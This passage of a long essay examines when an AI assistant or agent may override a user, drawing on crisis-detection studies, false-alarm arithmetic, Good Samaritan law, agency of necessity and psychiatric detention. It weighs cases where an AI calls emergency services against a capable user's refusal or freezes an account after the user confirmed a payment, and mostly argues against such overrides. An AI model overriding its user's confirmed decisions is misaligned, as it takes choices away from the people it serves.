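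The researchers suggest that developers' instructions may explain part of the gap. Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' interests and to share information they would want but have not requested, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from ever overriding the user's request. The researchers cannot tell from the data whether this is the cause. If it is, OpenAI's models are applying the rule too broadly, because pausing to ask whether someone is safe does not override their request.

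### Whether newer models do better

Newer models do better when users state their distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 gave the response OpenAI wanted in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version released two months earlier. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reported a rise from 56% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 86% for Opus 4.5. Both companies tested their own models against their own standards, but *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that an MIT laboratory also found OpenAI's new model significantly improved in simulated crises.

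Models have also become better at detecting hints of suicidal intent. In a study described by Peart and colleagues, Wei and colleagues embedded culturally specific signs of such intent in 15-turn conversations. GPT-4o mini mentioned the risk in 5.6% of its responses, GPT-4o in 8.3% and GPT-5 in 41.7%.

Progress on danger that emerges slowly is harder to measure. OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm had improved by 50%, but it did not give the starting rate. It also introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Two months later, GPT-5.5 scored 3% on the test with spread-out signs. The results are compatible because OpenAI had worked on acute danger, while each sign in the other test was too weak to suggest a crisis by itself.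 Developers have since released newer models that may do better.

A better model also does not guarantee that a warning reaches anyone. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that alerts meant for parents had not reached them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* attributes most of ChatGPT's failures to block harmful content to a classifier underestimating how serious the content was.

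### Language models as judges of capacity

A distressed user may still be able to decide, so an AI that recognises danger has to judge capacity separately. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet case summaries of 234 people whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. A board of three specialists had examined each person and recommended full guardianship, some other measure or none. The models chose from the same options.

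Gemini 3 Pro did best, agreeing with the board in 86.3% of cases, but recommending full guardianship for everyone would have matched the board in 65.8%. The models did worst with 27 people for whom the board had recommended a form of guardianship that people request for themselves on grounds such as old age or illness. They agreed with the board in only about 30% of these cases and often recommended full guardianship instead. The summaries did not record whether the person had asked for guardianship, which was legally relevant. But Aydogan and colleagues also attribute the errors to the models giving too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities a person still had.

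An AI that made the same mistake with chatbot users would overrule people whose capacity was only partly impaired. It would also have much less information, because the Turkish summaries included doctors' findings about matters such as insight and judgment, which a chatbot would have to work out for itself. Guardianship also concerns a person's affairs in general, while the user in Case 2 has one decision to make. A model could do well on these summaries and still be unable to question a distressed user and find a defect in one of the four abilities.

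A more modest use of AI is to find patients whom a clinician should assess. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Sandlin, Arze and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening model built from the hospital records of 51,195 people aged 65 or over. Given one patient whom reviewers thought lacked capacity and one whom they thought had it, the model ranked the first as the greater concern about 86% of the time. But the reviewers worked from old records without meeting the patients, and they relied partly on the same signs as the model. When limited to flagging at most 15% of patients, the model found only a minority of those at risk. A flag would lead to an assessment, so a patient flagged by mistake would have an unnecessary conversation rather than lose the chance to make their own decision.

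Language models can be good at reading psychiatric interviews. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models read transcripts of three simulated interviews and rated 100 symptoms and signs. The best two, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 0.72 for accuracy, placing them at the 64th percentile of 108 early-career clinicians who had watched the recordings. GPT-5.1 scored 0.81 on the interview about depression but only 0.60 on the one about schizophrenia. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that were not there. The models more often answered that they could not tell, which is the better mistake for an AI to make if it would otherwise override someone.

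Different models can also disagree about the same person. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to create 880 automated raters, then applied them to 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in symptom scores, while stable differences between the people explained 10.5%. For 40% of the participants, on average, two raters of at least moderate accuracy disagreed about whether to flag the person. Depression is not incapacity, but if assessments of capacity varied as much, a user's power to refuse help would depend partly on which model a company used.

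### False alarms when danger is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when few people are in danger. As an illustration, suppose that a company monitors 1,000,000 users and that 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in danger. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the users in danger, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else. It therefore flags 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. The share of flags that are right is:

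1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

The 0.15% figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07%, including some of the same users, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure danger only roughly, since some people who write about a plan will not act on it and others in danger write nothing explicit. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If the first share is still 0.15%, 1.8 million of them show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent each week. The detector in the example would flag about 1.6 million of those people, along with nearly 12 million others.

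Raising the detector's specificity from 99% to 99.9% would cut the number of people wrongly flagged in the original million from 9,985 to about 1,000, and 57% of its flags would be right. OpenAI's own system may be closer to 99.9%. If the company arrived at 0.15% by counting flagged users, its system can't have been wrongly flagging 1% of everyone. But OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

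The 12% figure applies when a company monitors everyone for signs of danger. The user in Case 2 has said they took an overdose, so the chance of real danger is far above 0.15% before any detector runs. Some people who write such a message are working on a story or testing the chatbot, but the AI can ask whether they are.

### How likely danger must be before acting

Whether a 12% chance of danger is enough depends on what the AI would do about it. Let p be the probability that the user is in danger, B the benefit of acting if they are, and C the harm of acting if they are not. The expected value of acting is:

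pB − (1 − p)C

Acting on a flag has a positive expected value when p, the probability that the flag is right, is greater than C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of a correct intervention and C is the harm of a mistaken one. If B is 9 and C is 1, the threshold is 10%, so a flag that is right 12% of the time is enough. If C is 2, the threshold rises to 18%, and the same flag is not enough. The decision changes when C passes about 1.2, so two developers who disagreed slightly about the harm of a mistaken police visit could make opposite decisions about every flagged user.

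The milder steps on the scale of interference need much less evidence. Someone who is shown a crisis line number they don't need loses a few seconds. If C is 0.1 for that step, the threshold is about 1%. A brief pause to warn the user in Case 3 also does little harm, unless the payment is urgent. The threshold for sending the police is 50% if sending them to the wrong person does as much harm as a justified visit does good.

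A model has a threshold even if its developer never chooses values for B and C. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used this formula to work backwards from models' decisions in invented medical cases. They asked each model how likely a patient was to need emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do. A model that tells people to go to hospital at a low probability behaves as if a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted trip.

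An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recognised only 48% of the emergencies in these cases and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients to hospital. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 recognised 94% to 100% of the emergencies but wrongly referred 12% to 28% of the other patients. All the models were good at ranking patients by urgency, so Yamin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the models traded off missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it recognised rose by about half without more unnecessary referrals.

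These false-alarm rates are at least ten times the 1% in the example above, although patients with medical complaints are harder to tell apart than ordinary chatbot users. Most of the models were also poorly calibrated, so when a model put the chance of an emergency at 10%, the true rate in such cases could be quite different. To apply the formula, a developer would have to check a model's estimates against expert-reviewed cases.

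### What human review changes

Human reviewers who read flagged conversations can remove many of the false alarms before anyone acts. In the illustrative example, suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags, dismiss 90% of the mistaken ones, and do not tend to make the same mistakes as the detector. They would confirm the flags on 1,215 people in danger and about 1,000 others, so 55% of the confirmed flags would be right, well above both 10% and 18%. But they would also dismiss the flags on 135 people in real danger, in addition to the 150 the detector missed.

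Review also takes time, which someone who has taken an overdose may not have. OpenAI's staff check a conversation before the company alerts a user's chosen contact, and they aim to finish in under an hour, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT*. With 1.2 billion users, the detector in the example would produce about 13.6 million flags a week, enough to occupy some 28,000 full-time reviewers at five minutes per flag. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up. A company with few reviewers has to make its detector flag fewer people, and will then miss more of those in danger.

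Human experts also do not reliably recognise danger. Peart and colleagues cite research on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Many people who later die therefore do not seem to be in danger at the time, though the figure does not show how often such judgments are wrong, because it leaves out everyone who survived. A reviewer who sees only a transcript has even less information than the staff did.

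### Why the sum does not settle a capable refusal

If the AI in Case 2 is 99% sure that the overdose is life-threatening, then with B at 9 the formula favours calling an ambulance unless a mistaken call would do about a hundred times as much harm as a justified one would do good. But the Massachusetts court held in Catherine Shine's case that a capable patient may refuse treatment however great the danger, so a detector that made the AI more certain of the danger would not give it more authority to act.

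The formula resembles the emergency exception's condition that the harm from not treating must outweigh the harm that treatment threatens. But the exception has other conditions, and a large benefit can't make up for failing one. In the formula, a refusal can only add to C, and a large enough B will always outweigh it, whereas in law, a refusal the patient made while capable takes away the doctor's permission to act. This is why Georgette Malette's doctor owed her damages.

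Applying the formula to capacity would not rescue the argument. If p is the probability that the user can't decide, and the threshold is again 10%, the AI may override anyone with more than a one-in-ten chance of lacking capacity. Among users just above that threshold, it would override about nine capable people for each one who lacked capacity. The English Act requires a reasonable belief that the person lacks capacity, which a one-in-ten chance does not support. The rule would also abandon the presumption of capacity, much as the 0.10 rule at Craig Miller's hospital did.

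The formula is more useful when nobody has refused, or when the AI is considering something short of an override. In Case 1, it helps show why a fairly small chance of death can justify calling an ambulance for a user who has stopped replying. In Case 2, it supports warning the user, urging them to accept help and asking what they understand about the overdose. If their answers show no sign of incapacity, a higher estimate of the danger is a reason to keep trying to persuade them, but it does not entitle the AI to call for help.

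## Good Samaritan statutes and emergency authority over another's affairs

Every American state has a Good Samaritan statute, which shields volunteers who help injured strangers from liability for ordinary mistakes, so that fear of a lawsuit does not stop people from helping. A company could hope for the same protection if its AI sent an ambulance to the wrong house. The statutes limit liability but do not give anyone a right to rescue a person who refuses, and they cover people in physical danger, not their savings. Older rules about agents and absent owners cover property, and some expressly allow an agent to disobey.

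### What the statutes protect

California's statute, *Health and Safety Code* section 1799.102, contains most of the usual conditions. The rescuer must act "in good faith, and not for compensation" and must give care or assistance at the scene of an emergency, which excludes hospital emergency departments. An ordinary volunteer who meets these conditions is liable for damages only for gross negligence or willful or wanton misconduct. Bandaging a wound too tightly is probably an ordinary mistake, but driving drunk to take the victim to hospital is probably gross negligence.

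The statutes are also meant for people who had no duty to help. California's section leaves existing legal duties unchanged. Florida's special rule for health workers who answer a sudden call inside a hospital covers them only if the person they help is not already their patient.

An immunity from damages is much weaker than a right to act. Suppose a hiker with a broken ankle tells a stranger not to carry her down the mountain. She would have to let him if he had a right to carry her, but an immunity only protects him from some of her claims if he injures her, and she may still push him away. He might lose even that protection. California's statute does not mention objections, but a court could easily decide that carrying off someone who has said no is willful misconduct.

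### When the victim objects

The Florida Statutes' *Good Samaritan Act; immunity from civil liability* (2025) protects rescuers only if they give emergency care "without objection of the injured victim".

In *Botte v. Pomeroy* (1983), Florida's District Court of Appeal considered whether the Good Samaritan Act protected a man who had allegedly moved an injured person against his wishes. Early one morning in July 1978, Robert Botte, who was 18, lay outside an apartment complex with a broken neck, apparently after a night of drinking and drugs. A man heard his shouts and came out to help. Botte said he asked the man to call an ambulance but not to move him, because he had no feeling in his arms and legs. The man allegedly moved him about 15 feet into the light and took off his trousers. Botte became quadriplegic. The trial judge dismissed his claim under the Act, but the appeal court revived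 it because, if his account was true, he had objected.

The judges reached this result unwillingly. They thought many people in pain will naturally cry "don't touch me, it hurts", and they complained that the statute's wording lets the injured person control the rescue. They also disliked Florida's requirement that the rescuer act as an ordinary, reasonably prudent person would. A rescuer that careful would usually win a negligence case without any statute. They concluded that, as the law stood, helping an accident victim did not seem "a very good idea".

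They were right that a cry of pain is not always a decision, but Botte's case illustrates this poorly because he had asked for one kind of help, refused another and given a good reason. He also knew that he had lost feeling in his limbs, which his rescuer could not see. A rescuer who is unsure whether "don't touch me" is a reflex can ask. An AI will often meet partial objections like Botte's, such as from a user who wants to know how to treat a burn but does not want anyone to come. It can respect the refusal and still give the help the user asked for.

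Botte's case then went to a jury, which found that the Act protected the defence. In *Botte v. Pomeroy* (1986), the District Court of Appeal of Florida ordered a new trial because of mistakes about evidence. Among other things, the trial judge had excluded a doctor who was ready to testify that moving Botte had aggravated his injury.

### The car that might have exploded

Another case in which a rescuer moved someone led California to rewrite its statute. On Halloween night in 2004, a car carrying Alexandra Van Horn hit a kerb and a light pole at about 45 miles per hour. Lisa Torti, a traveller in another car, pulled her out. Torti testified that she had seen smoke and liquid and feared that the car would "blow up". Other witnesses saw no smoke, and Van Horn said that Torti had yanked her out "like a rag doll". Van Horn was permanently paralysed afterwards and sued Torti for negligence.

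At the time, section 1799.102 covered anyone who gave "emergency care at the scene of an emergency". In *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008), four of the seven justices of the Supreme Court of California held that this meant emergency *medical* care, which Torti did not claim to have given. They pointed out that the section belongs to a part of the code about emergency medical services, where "emergency" means a need for immediate medical attention. They also thought protecting every kind of help would largely destroy the old rule that people who choose to help must be careful.

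Justice Baxter replied that the majority had added a word to the statute and produced absurd results. Under the majority's reading, he argued, a rescuer could be sued for injuring someone while carrying them out of a burning building or bringing them ashore from the water, but would be immune for injuring the same person while trying to resuscitate them.

The legislature agreed with Baxter on this point. An amendment that took effect in August 2009 extended the protection to "medical or nonmedical care", while denying it to ordinary volunteers who are grossly negligent. The amendment applied only to lawsuits filed after that date, so it did not cover Torti.

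Even the wider statute is hard to apply to an AI. A chatbot that talks someone through resuscitation is assisting in an emergency, but it is debatable whether the chatbot is "at the scene" when its software runs in a distant data centre and only the phone and, in a sense, its voice are present. The statute probably does not cover a user who is about to lose money in a bank transfer and needs no medical attention, because the amendment widened the kinds of care that count but did not change the definition of an emergency that the court had relied on.

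### Duties to rescue, and rescues once begun

American common law does not normally require anyone to help a stranger, so a strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown is not normally liable to the family. The Supreme Court of California explained that early judges cared more about people who did harm than about people who "merely did nothing".

A few American states and many European countries legally require people to help someone in danger. Vermont requires reasonable assistance to someone in grave physical danger if the helper can give it safely, though the maximum fine for refusing is only $100. In Germany and France, failing to help a person in danger can be a crime punishable by prison. Calling the emergency services is often enough to comply.

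A legal duty to rescue does not necessarily entitle the rescuer to ignore a refusal. In 2019 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittals of two doctors who had not tried to save patients who had freely decided to die. The court held that the general duty to help did not require a rescue against the patients' will. A duty to rescue would therefore add a reason to call an ambulance in Case 1, where the emergency exception already supports the call. It would give an AI much less reason to override the user in Case 2, unless the user's refusal was not a free decision.

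Someone with no duty to start a rescue can still acquire duties by starting one. The Supreme Court of California quotes an old New York case for the principle that a person who begins to help, even without pay, may have to do so carefully. A rescuer should not leave the victim worse off, either by increasing the danger or by causing the victim to rely on help that does not come. A man who carries an unconscious stranger off a busy road and then leaves him in a snowdrift would be liable, even though he was free to walk past.

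Reliance is the greater danger with a chatbot. If the AI in Case 1 writes that help is on its way when nobody has called, a user who can still read the message may stop trying to reach a neighbour. An AI might also persuade a distressed user not to wake a friend by promising to stay with them, and then reach a usage limit. Developers can avoid both failures by having the AI report only what it has done and pass the user to a person before the conversation ends.

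A rescuer's duty to continue carefully does not permit them to continue over the person's objection. If the person recovers enough to refuse further help, the rescuer can stop after making sure that stopping does not create a new danger. The "rescue doctrine" lets injured rescuers claim damages from whoever caused the danger, as the Colorado Lawyer's *The Rescue Doctrine* (2021) explains, but it does not give them any power over the person in danger.

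### Whether a paid AI service could be a volunteer

Most Good Samaritan statutes protect only people who help for free, but many users pay a monthly subscription for an AI. The company could argue that the subscription pays for answers and software, and that users pay nothing extra when the AI calls an ambulance. Human professionals have made similar arguments successfully. The Texas Supreme Court protected a doctor who helped deliver a baby in a hospital, where doctors are normally paid, because he showed that neither he nor any other local doctor would have charged for it.

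But that doctor was only visiting the hospital and answered a call for help. An AI that responds to an overdose does so as part of the service the company sells. The argument is especially weak if the company advertises emergency alerts as a feature, because the user is then paying for the rescue, much as a hotel guest pays for the lifeguard. It is easier to argue that a free chatbot is a volunteer, although a company that earns money from advertising or users' data is not obviously acting "gratuitously", the word used in Florida's statute.

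The AI developer would also have to be a defendant the statute covers. Horty Springer, a law firm, summarises a Florida case in which a company that supplied a nurse anaesthetist to a hospital was sued after a burn victim died. The Good Samaritan Act covered the hospital's treatment of the patient but did not shield the nurse's employer. The Act in its present form refers to "any person", and lawyers often count companies as persons, so a court might decide differently about an AI developer, though no developer should rely on that.

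A Good Samaritan statute for AI might be sensible for Case 1, where fear of liability could discourage a company from sending help to a silent user. It would not help in Case 2 if, like Florida's, it required that the victim had not objected. If it omitted that condition, the user could lose the power to sue over an unwanted rescue, and the company would still need another reason to think the rescue was right.

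### Acting for an owner who cannot be reached

In *Re F*, the English case about sterilising a woman who could not consent, Lord Goff (1989) treated medical care as only one example of the wider principle of necessity, which also covers rescuing property. In the older examples, people could destroy a house to stop a fire from spreading, as they did in London in 1666, or enter a neighbour's land to protect their own. Lord Goff added cases in which someone acts for the benefit of the person affected, such as dragging a man out of the path of a car, saving his animals or goods, and sometimes managing his affairs.

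The best-interests test applies to all these cases, but Lord Goff also required that the helper could not practicably communicate with the person being helped. He thought an emergency mattered mainly because it leaves no time to ask. Someone looking after property whose owner is away for months may also be unable to ask, even without a sudden crisis.

The clearest examples come from agency law, where an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, under the principal's control. A ship's master was such an agent. If a storm damaged the cargo when he was months from home, he could not ask the owners what to do, so the law let him sell it or borrow money for repairs. Lawyers call this authority agency of necessity. It can bind an owner who has agreed to nothing, so an Australian law textbook from Thomson Reuters gives four conditions for it. The first is that the agent already has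 the owner's property in their care.

Judges apply the condition about communication strictly, as a dispute over a load of tomatoes shows. A railway company was carrying the tomatoes to Covent Garden, London's fruit and vegetable market, and sold them at Weymouth because some had gone bad by the time the ship arrived. According to LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law*, the company had to pay damages because it could have asked the owner for instructions when the ship arrived. Selling the tomatoes may well have been sensible, but the owner had the right to decide.

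As a general rule, when something unforeseen happens and an agent can't practicably reach the principal, the agent may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* illustrates this with the case of an American importer of French champagne. During the Second World War, a competitor sold wine in bottles with a red stripe like the one on the French producer's champagne. The importer's contract did not allow it to sue on the producer's behalf, but France was under German occupation and the importer could not contact the producer. A court let the importer sue anyway. Section 47 of the American Law Institute's 1958 Restatement (Second) of Agency contains essentially the same rule, and applies it where the original instructions did not cover what happened.

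The rule can also let an agent depart from the literal wording of an instruction. In *Bartlett v. Sparkman* (1888), a Missouri man with a sick wife sent a messenger to fetch Dr. McCowen. The messenger could not get him, and would have had to ride fourteen miles back to ask what to do. The court treated this as an emergency that could justify extraordinary powers. The husband had named one doctor, but he wanted a doctor for his wife, and the messenger had no reason to think he would prefer no doctor to a different one.

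Some American statutes go further and explicitly let an agent disobey the principal. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) reproduces section 2320, which gives an agent "power to disobey instructions" if doing so is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate with the principal. The Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) has nearly the same rule and traces it to the Field Code, a model civil code drafted for New York in the nineteenth century. This wording is probably the most promising legal support a developer could find for overrides.

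The second half of that sentence, however, removes most of this authority. The power exists for cases where the agent cannot consult the principal in time. Lord Goff observed that modern communications have overcome the difficulty that once gave ships' masters their authority. An AI agent that can message its user in a second needs such authority even less than a captain with a radio does.

Kleinberger (2011) writes in his textbook on agency that a computer program cannot legally be an agent, even if it acts as an intermediary. A court would have to ask what the company or the user had authorised, because the software cannot hold a power to disobey. The legal rules therefore apply to AI agents only by analogy. The analogy is still close, because an AI agent with the login to a bank account has someone else's property in its care and instructions that cannot cover every situation.

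### Managing another person's affairs in civil law

Countries whose law descends from Roman law have a general doctrine for people who act on another's behalf without being their agent, called *negotiorum gestio*, or the management of another's affairs. *Management of Another’s Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* (Jansen, 2012) gives the example of someone who repairs a dilapidated house while its owner is away. Roman law treated the manager and the owner almost as if they had made a contract. The manager had to act with care and account for what he had done, and later gained the right to recover his expenses.

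Common law has no equally general doctrine, and courts tend to view uninvited helpers unfavourably. If a man mows his neighbour's lawn while the neighbour is on holiday and then sends a bill, lawyers call him an officious intermeddler, and the neighbour owes him nothing. There are exceptions. For example, a doctor who treats an unconscious patient can usually charge a reasonable fee. The same question of who pays could arise if an AI agent hired a locksmith or a lawyer on its own initiative. If the agent could easily have asked the user, the company behind it has little ground for passing on the cost.

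Section 677 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, requires the manager to act in the principal's interests, taking account of the principal's "real or putative intent". Putative intent is what the principal would presumably want, and it matters when their real intent is unknown. Section 681 also requires the manager to notify the principal as soon as appropriate and, unless delay is dangerous, wait for the principal's decision.

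Under section 678, a manager who should have realised that the principal did not want the intervention must pay for any resulting damage, even if they handled the matter with perfect care. Suppose a woman tells her neighbour to leave her old garden wall alone, and he has it rebuilt anyway. If the builder's lorry damages her drains through nobody's fault, the neighbour must pay. Under section 680, people who act to avert imminent danger are liable only for intent and gross negligence. That would help a neighbour who had to guess what she wanted while the wall was falling down, but would hardly help one who had her written refusal.

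The Swiss Code of Obligations (1911) is harsher still. Someone who acts against the principal's express or recognisable will is liable even for accidents, unless they prove that these would have happened anyway. The rule does not apply if the principal's prohibition was immoral or illegal. A developer who argued that it is immoral to forbid rescue from an overdose would again have to show that the user has a duty to accept help.

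German law disregards the principal's will in one situation, set out in section 679, where the principal would otherwise fail to perform in time either a duty that matters to the public or a legal duty to support someone. For example, a neighbour may feed a child whose father refuses to buy food, and then claim the cost from the father. The neighbour acts against the wishes of a person who is present and capable, but the justification is the father's duty to the child, not the neighbour's opinion of what is good for the father.

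Jansen doubts that such different rules belong together, and he notes that lawyers have explained the doctrine in very different ways. Since the eighteenth century, some have based it on the principal's presumed consent. More recently, economists have described it as a hypothetical contract, which the law supplies because a real one would have been too costly for the parties to make. Neither explanation fits a principal at a keyboard, because the AI can ask for their actual agreement in one message.

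### The savings in Case 3

In Case 3, the best argument for letting the agent depart from the order to send the savings starts from the messenger in Missouri. The user presumably wants to pay a genuine seller or help a relative in trouble, just as the husband wanted a doctor. If the recipient is a fraudster, following the instruction literally defeats its purpose. The user may also not have foreseen the suspicion of fraud when giving the order.

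The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) explains why this argument is not enough. It bases an agent's actual authority on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated. When the agent first spots the warning signs, it may reasonably doubt that the user wants this payment, and it can ask. Once the user has read the warning and confirmed the order, the agent cannot reasonably believe that the user wants the payment blocked.

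An AI agent with a task resembles a person who has accepted instructions more than a neighbour who has none. Section 665 of the German Civil Code, in the title on mandates, allows such a person to depart from an instruction if they can assume that the principal would approve on learning the facts. But they must first report the problem and wait for the principal's decision, unless waiting is dangerous. In Case 3, waiting is safe because the money stays where it is, so under this rule, as under soft paternalism, the AI would pause to warn the user and then let the user decide.

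If the agent instead froze the account after the user had confirmed, the agency rules would not protect it. California's power to disobey would not apply, because the agent had time to communicate with the user and had done so. By analogy with section 678, if a company froze a German user's account and the user lost a €20,000 deposit to a seller who turned out to be genuine, the company would be liable even if its suspicion had been reasonable. If the recipient was a fraudster, the user might have no loss to claim for, but the company would still have taken the decision away from them.

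Under section 675k of the German Civil Code, a bank and its customer can agree that the bank may block a card or similar means of payment if it suspects unauthorised or fraudulent use, so the bank does not have to guess at the customer's presumed will. The bank must tell the customer about the block, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, and must normally give its reasons. It must lift the block once those reasons no longer apply. The rule is mainly useful against thieves who use someone else's card, and it is less clear that it covers a customer who has been deceived into paying.

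That difference matters for an AI agent too. If there is good evidence that a thief has taken over the user's account and is giving the instructions, the agent does not override the user by ignoring those instructions, because they are not the user's. It should then try to reach the user through a channel the thief does not control.

Emergency authority fits best when the agent can't reach the user. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a builder's invoice at midnight, then boards a ten-hour flight without internet access. At ten to midnight, the agent discovers that someone has altered the invoice to send the money to a different account. A completed transfer may be impossible to reverse, and a short delay will probably do the builder little harm. The instruction did not provide for a forged invoice, and the user evidently meant to pay the builder. The agent may hold the payment, send the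 user a message explaining why, and leave the decision until the plane lands. It should not cancel the contract with the builder or move the rest of the user's money, since neither is needed to prevent the loss.

The answer changes if the user foresaw the problem and wrote before boarding that the builder had changed banks, that the agent would probably see a fraud warning, and that it should pay anyway. The user is still unreachable, and the agent may still be worried about the new account, but it already has the answer to the question it would have asked. Unless it has found something the user's message did not cover, it has no emergency authority to block the payment.

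## Detaining a person or warning others against the person's wishes

The rules on consent, rescue and agency do not cover a capable person who knows the danger and still refuses. Two other kinds of law do not depend on consent, so they allow action against someone who is awake and objecting. One lets police officers and doctors detain a person whom a mental disorder has made dangerous. The other lets therapists and companies break a confidence to prevent serious harm.

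### Emergency psychiatric detention

Every American state allows emergency admission to a psychiatric facility of a person in a mental health crisis who resists treatment, according to LawAtlas' *Short-Term Emergency Commitment Laws Summary Report* (2016). In California, a mental health disorder must make the person a danger to others, a danger to themselves or "gravely disabled", which roughly means unable to meet basic needs such as food and shelter. The State of California's *Welfare and Institutions Code Section 5150* lets police officers, members of mobile crisis teams and certain mental health professionals detain the person for up to 72 hours for assessment and crisis care if they have probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds based on facts. Public.Law's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 5250* allows up to 14 more days of intensive treatment if, among other conditions, the facility's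 professional staff find that the person is still dangerous or gravely disabled.

Other states set different limits. A table by the North Dakota Legislative Council (2016) gives 23 hours for North Dakota, 120 hours for Pennsylvania and five court days for Oregon. Detention rates vary far more. Lee and Cohen (2020), in *Incidences of Involuntary Psychiatric Detentions in 25 U.S. States*, found yearly rates from 29 per 100,000 people in Connecticut to 966 in Florida. Florida is unlikely to have 33 times as many dangerous people per head, so much of the gap must come from local law, practice and record-keeping.

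*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) describes Pennsylvania's procedure for involuntary hospitalization. Suppose a woman hears her brother say he is going to kill himself. She calls a public hotline, and a government delegate decides whether her account is serious enough for an evaluation. Delegates approve 84% of calls, and police officers and doctors don't need their approval. The police take the brother to an emergency department, where a doctor, who need not be a psychiatrist, must see him within two hours. If the doctor finds him dangerous because of mental illness, the hospital can hold him for up to five days on that doctor's judgment alone. To hold him longer, the hospital needs a court's approval. A magistrate usually hears the case about three days after the evaluation and can add 20 days, and later extensions can last 90 or 180 days. Doctors ask for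 an extension in only about half of cases, so the court has no petition to decide in the rest.

None of these lists of people who may order a detention includes an AI. An AI or the company that runs it can only make a report, and someone with legal authority has to decide what to do. The report may still matter a great deal. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, doctors hospitalised 78% of the people they evaluated. A delegate may turn away a caller who did not personally hear the threat, but a company with the transcript would not have that problem.

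### Suicidal intent and the right to refuse

Detention statutes require mental disorder and danger, and a person can meet both conditions while being fully able to understand and appreciate their situation and reason about it. These statutes would not have helped Catherine Shine's doctors, because asthma is not a mental disorder. They would also not help in Case 2 if the user had taken too many painkillers for a toothache and did not want a fuss. If the user took the overdose to die, the police or a doctor could probably detain them for evaluation, even if they refused lucidly.

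McNeilly and colleagues give ambulance crews similar advice. They describe an "emergency exception" to the right to refuse care for suicidal patients who may appear capable. The name is unfortunate, because the emergency exception in consent law covers only people who cannot decide, whereas this one rests on the threat the patient poses. They also think crews may often set aside an advance directive when a patient is unresponsive after a suicide attempt, since people usually write such documents with natural illness or an accident in mind.

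Part of their justification is that suicidal intent in an otherwise healthy person can be seen as irrational, and that researchers have linked it to weaker decision-making. That link is a reason to assess the patient carefully, but most of the depressed patients in Grisso and Appelbaum's study showed no impairment. If wanting to die is enough to prove irrationality, no suicidal person can pass the assessment.

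A better argument is that suicidal crises are often short. Emanuel and colleagues cite research that most people who die by suicide planned it only very briefly. A short hold gives the person time to find out whether they still want to die, and soft paternalism allows that kind of temporary interference. This argument supports a night in hospital. It is weaker for five days and weaker still for 14, because by then the staff have had plenty of time to ask the person whether they still want to die.

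The power to detain people also does not include a general power to treat them. McNeilly and colleagues cite *Rivers v. Katz*, a 1986 New York case, as grounds for treating people in an acute psychiatric emergency who are an immediate or substantial threat. But the case is better known for the court's ruling that, outside such emergencies, committed patients may refuse antipsychotic drugs unless a judge finds that they lack the capacity to decide.

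### Whether detention helps

American hospitals admit people against their will about 1.2 million times a year, by the best estimate Emanuel and colleagues could find. It is hard to establish whether this makes them safer. *Beyond risk*, a 2025 article on hospital care for suicidal people, cites a meta-analysis in which the suicide rate in the three months after discharge was about 100 times the global average, and about 200 times for patients admitted because of suicidal thoughts or attempts. But hospitals admit people because they are in severe danger, so high rates afterwards do not show that the hospital caused the deaths.

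Emanuel and colleagues got around this problem by using differences between doctors. In an Allegheny County emergency department, the next free doctor takes the next urgent case, so which doctor a patient gets is close to chance. The doctors differ a lot. One near the lenient end hospitalises 64% of patients and one near the strict end 93%. The researchers compared patients who arrived at the same hospital in the same kind of shift but happened to see different doctors. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

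effect of hospitalisation = difference in outcomes / difference in hospitalisation rates

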